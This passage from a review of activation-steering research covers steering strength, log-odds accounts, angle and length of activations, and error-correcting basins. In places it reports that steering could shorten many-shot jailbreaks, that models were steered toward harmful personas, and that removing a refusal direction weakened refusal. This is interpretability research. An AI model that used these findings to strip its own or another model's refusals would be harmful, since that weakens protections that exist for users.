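The experiments refute the claim that a direction always means the same thing at every strength. They don't show how often vectors from ordinary contrasting prompts change meaning with strength, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear. The practical advice is to test each intervention thoroughly instead of relying on the hypothesis.

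### Concepts on a curve

A single direction can't capture some concepts. For example, Hewitt cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models represent the days of the week arranged in a ring.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is then (−0.38, 0.78). If this vector meant "one day later", adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), would give Friday. Instead it gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is well outside the circle and has moved back from Thursday's direction towards Wednesday's.

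A fixed vector can still push every activation towards one day, because each day has its own direction from the ring's centre. Hewitt treats the ring as a mild exception because a linear classifier can still identify the day from it. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more radical exception in small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. These networks had learned to repeat sequences and represented positions in layers like those of an onion.

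### Steering as a change in belief

Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes a model's belief in a concept, meaning the probability it gives to answers that fit the concept. They compare steering with many-shot prompting, where the prompt contains dozens of examples of the desired behaviour. In their account, each example adds evidence, while steering changes the prior, the belief the model starts with.

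This explanation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the concept applies to the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, each unit of steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds. For example, if the log-odds start at −2 and each unit of steering strength adds 1, two units raise the probability to 50%.

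| Steps of steering | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |

The log-odds rise in a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle. If the log-odds had started at −6, the first two steps would have raised the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, and a researcher might have concluded that the vector did nothing.

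With examples in the prompt, the full formula is

log-odds = b + a × strength + g × Nᵏ

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting point, and a, g and k are constants fitted to the data. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. If b is −4, g is 1 and k is 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts this to 4. A little steering could therefore make a many-shot jailbreak much shorter.

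Bigelow and colleagues checked three predictions of this account. Behaviour should follow one S-curve as the number of examples grows and another as the steering strength grows. The two effects should also add in log-odds, so the steering strength determines how many examples the model needs to switch behaviour.

The researchers used difference-in-means vectors for five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and narcissism. They put up to 128 in-character example answers in the prompt, asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. The overall fit was about as good on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, but weaker,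 at 0.87, for a group of mostly benign traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science.

These results are strong for average behaviour, but only within a limited range of steering strengths. The curve stopped following the formula beyond a strength of about 3 for the harmful personas and about 1.5 for two personas related to moral nihilism. At large enough strengths, the answers drifted back towards 50%, which is chance. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

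The averages also hide differences between prompts. Some of Tan and colleagues' vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on certain prompts, although in theory steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt. An S-shaped average also doesn't show that each prompt follows an S-curve, because the average over many prompts could look just as smooth if the model's answer to each one switched abruptly from "No" to "Yes" at a different strength.

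### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) argue in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that the direction carries the concept, while the length affects whether the model stays fluent.

The activation (2, 1) from the earlier example has a length of 2.2 and lies 27 degrees from the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). Steering with strength 5 moves it to (5, 5), which has a length of 7.1 and lies 8 degrees from the concept vector. The activation (4, 2) points in the same direction as (2, 1) but is twice as long, and the same steering leaves it 13 degrees from the concept vector. If the concept's influence depends on this angle, the same steering strength affects some tokens more than others.

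Aparin and Gaintseva tested the claim about angle by training linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained some classifiers on the full activations, some on activations rescaled to length one, and some on the lengths alone. Rescaling reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while the classifiers trained on length alone performed near chance. This is good evidence that the information is in the direction of the activations, at least for these concepts. But the experiment tested detection, and the puzzle above is a reason not to assume that steering works the same way.

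They tested the claim about length by rotating activations to a fixed angle from the concept vector and then stretching them. At the strongest setting, the cosine of that angle was 0.7. At that setting, making the activations 20% longer than they were before steering improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best length may be greater.

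For strong steering, the result counts against some researchers' advice to rotate activations without changing their length, which they say keeps the activations normal. But length doesn't fully explain fluency. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a vector of fixed strength in the usual way and then restored the activations' original lengths, the models behaved much as they did without the restoration.

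Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold, so a strong concept crowds out the rest. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If an activation of length 10 starts at right angles to the concept, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the part unrelated to the concept from 10 to 7.1. Reaching the same cosine by addition would leave that part at 10 and increase the total length to 14.

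However, the models in the experiment rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so two activations that differ only in length give the next layer the same input. The layer's output is then added to the original activation, and it changes a longer activation proportionally less. A longer activation may therefore preserve fluency because later layers overwrite less of what it contains.

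The experiments steered only one layer in each model, three-quarters of the way through, and used only difference-in-means vectors. If angle carries the concept, researchers know which quantity to control, but the experiments don't answer the main question of why later layers respond sensibly to an angle changed by hand.

### Basins that correct errors

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third account, in which a model's layers pull activations into regions, called basins, that lead to coherent text. On this account, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin into another. The vector doesn't have to be accurate, because the later layers correct the error.

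To map the basins, the researchers took an activation from ordinary text, drew a circle through it around the origin and passed points on the circle through several layers. They then checked whether the layers had shrunk or magnified the differences between neighbouring points. Two activations from real text typically had a ridge between them, a stretch where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart, but pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics generally had none. The height of the ridge distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

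This comes close to the definition of naturalness Hewitt asks for. A steered activation could count as natural if the layers process it as they process activations from real text. The result also supports Hewitt's suspicion of averages. Some of the artificial activations came from a distribution with the same averages and covariances as the real ones, yet the models still processed them differently.

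In Llama 3 8B, Finlayson and colleagues often found two basins along the refusal direction. Activations from the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one, and activations from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in the other. Moving only the first token's activation in the sky answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations of later tokens mostly landed there without further steering. Researchers usually steer every token. Steering one was enough here, but this is a single example.

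The basin account predicts that steering fails when it stops short of the new basin or overshoots it, so the best strength should differ from token to token. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese. Their adaptive method set the strength for each token to reach the lowest point of the next basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

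| How the strength was set | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Lowest point of the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, in hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

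The prediction held, but the adaptive method produced only one to three points more Chinese than a well-chosen fixed strength. Choosing each strength in hindsight did considerably better on Wikipedia, so the lowest point of the basin is often not the best target. The adaptive method also stopped steering when an activation already seemed to be in the Chinese basin, which could help even if steering didn't work through basins. Heyman and Vandeputte also got better results by varying the strength between tokens, using a rule that doesn't involve basins.

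Basins would help explain several findings that don't fit well with a strictly linear picture. In 2024, jacob g w reported on the forum LessWrong that several steering vectors at right angles to each other could trigger very similar behaviour, as we would expect if they all lead into one basin. A weak push would fail because the layers return the activation to its old basin, and a very strong push would fail because it moves the activation outside the region of natural activations. Hewitt's four tasks on one line would also be less strange if the line passed through four basins. Researchers could check this by mapping the ridges along the line.

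The belief and basin accounts make the most clearly different predictions for a single prompt. If steering changes a belief, the log-odds should rise in a straight line with steering strength. If it moves activations between basins, the log-odds should barely change at first, jump as the activation crosses the ridge between basins, and then level off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, which could look alike in either case. Finlayson and colleagues followed single activations and found that the most likely next token switched from English to Chinese as the activation moved from one basin to the other. But the most likely token always switches at some point, even when the log-odds change smoothly, so this result doesn't distinguish the two accounts either.

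### Does steering show that a model uses a concept?

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to the added vector, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. Some vectors may work only by making certain words more likely at the last step.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors match the concepts they are meant to represent. If they do, breaking down a vector for apple trees with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the feature for apple trees. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than expected by chance.

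Steering vectors may therefore produce a behaviour without containing the concept as the model represents it. But the test assumes that the autoencoder has found the model's real concepts and that its features have accurate labels. If the autoencoder splits apple trees across a dozen features, or the feature has the wrong label, a good vector would fail the test. The test shows that two methods of finding concepts give different results, but not which method is wrong.

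A vector may also control something narrower than its name suggests. For example, the risk-taking vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues changed how models described themselves but not the choices they made.

A model probably uses a direction if removing it impairs the behaviour and if, in unsteered runs, the activation's natural component along it predicts when the behaviour will occur. Removing Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction impaired refusal in 13 models, and the activity of Anthropic's emotion vectors differed before destructive actions even without steering. Both findings are better evidence than the effect of adding a vector. Hewitt's four-task vector has a clear effect at each of its four strengths, but this doesn't show that the model has a single concept covering all four tasks.
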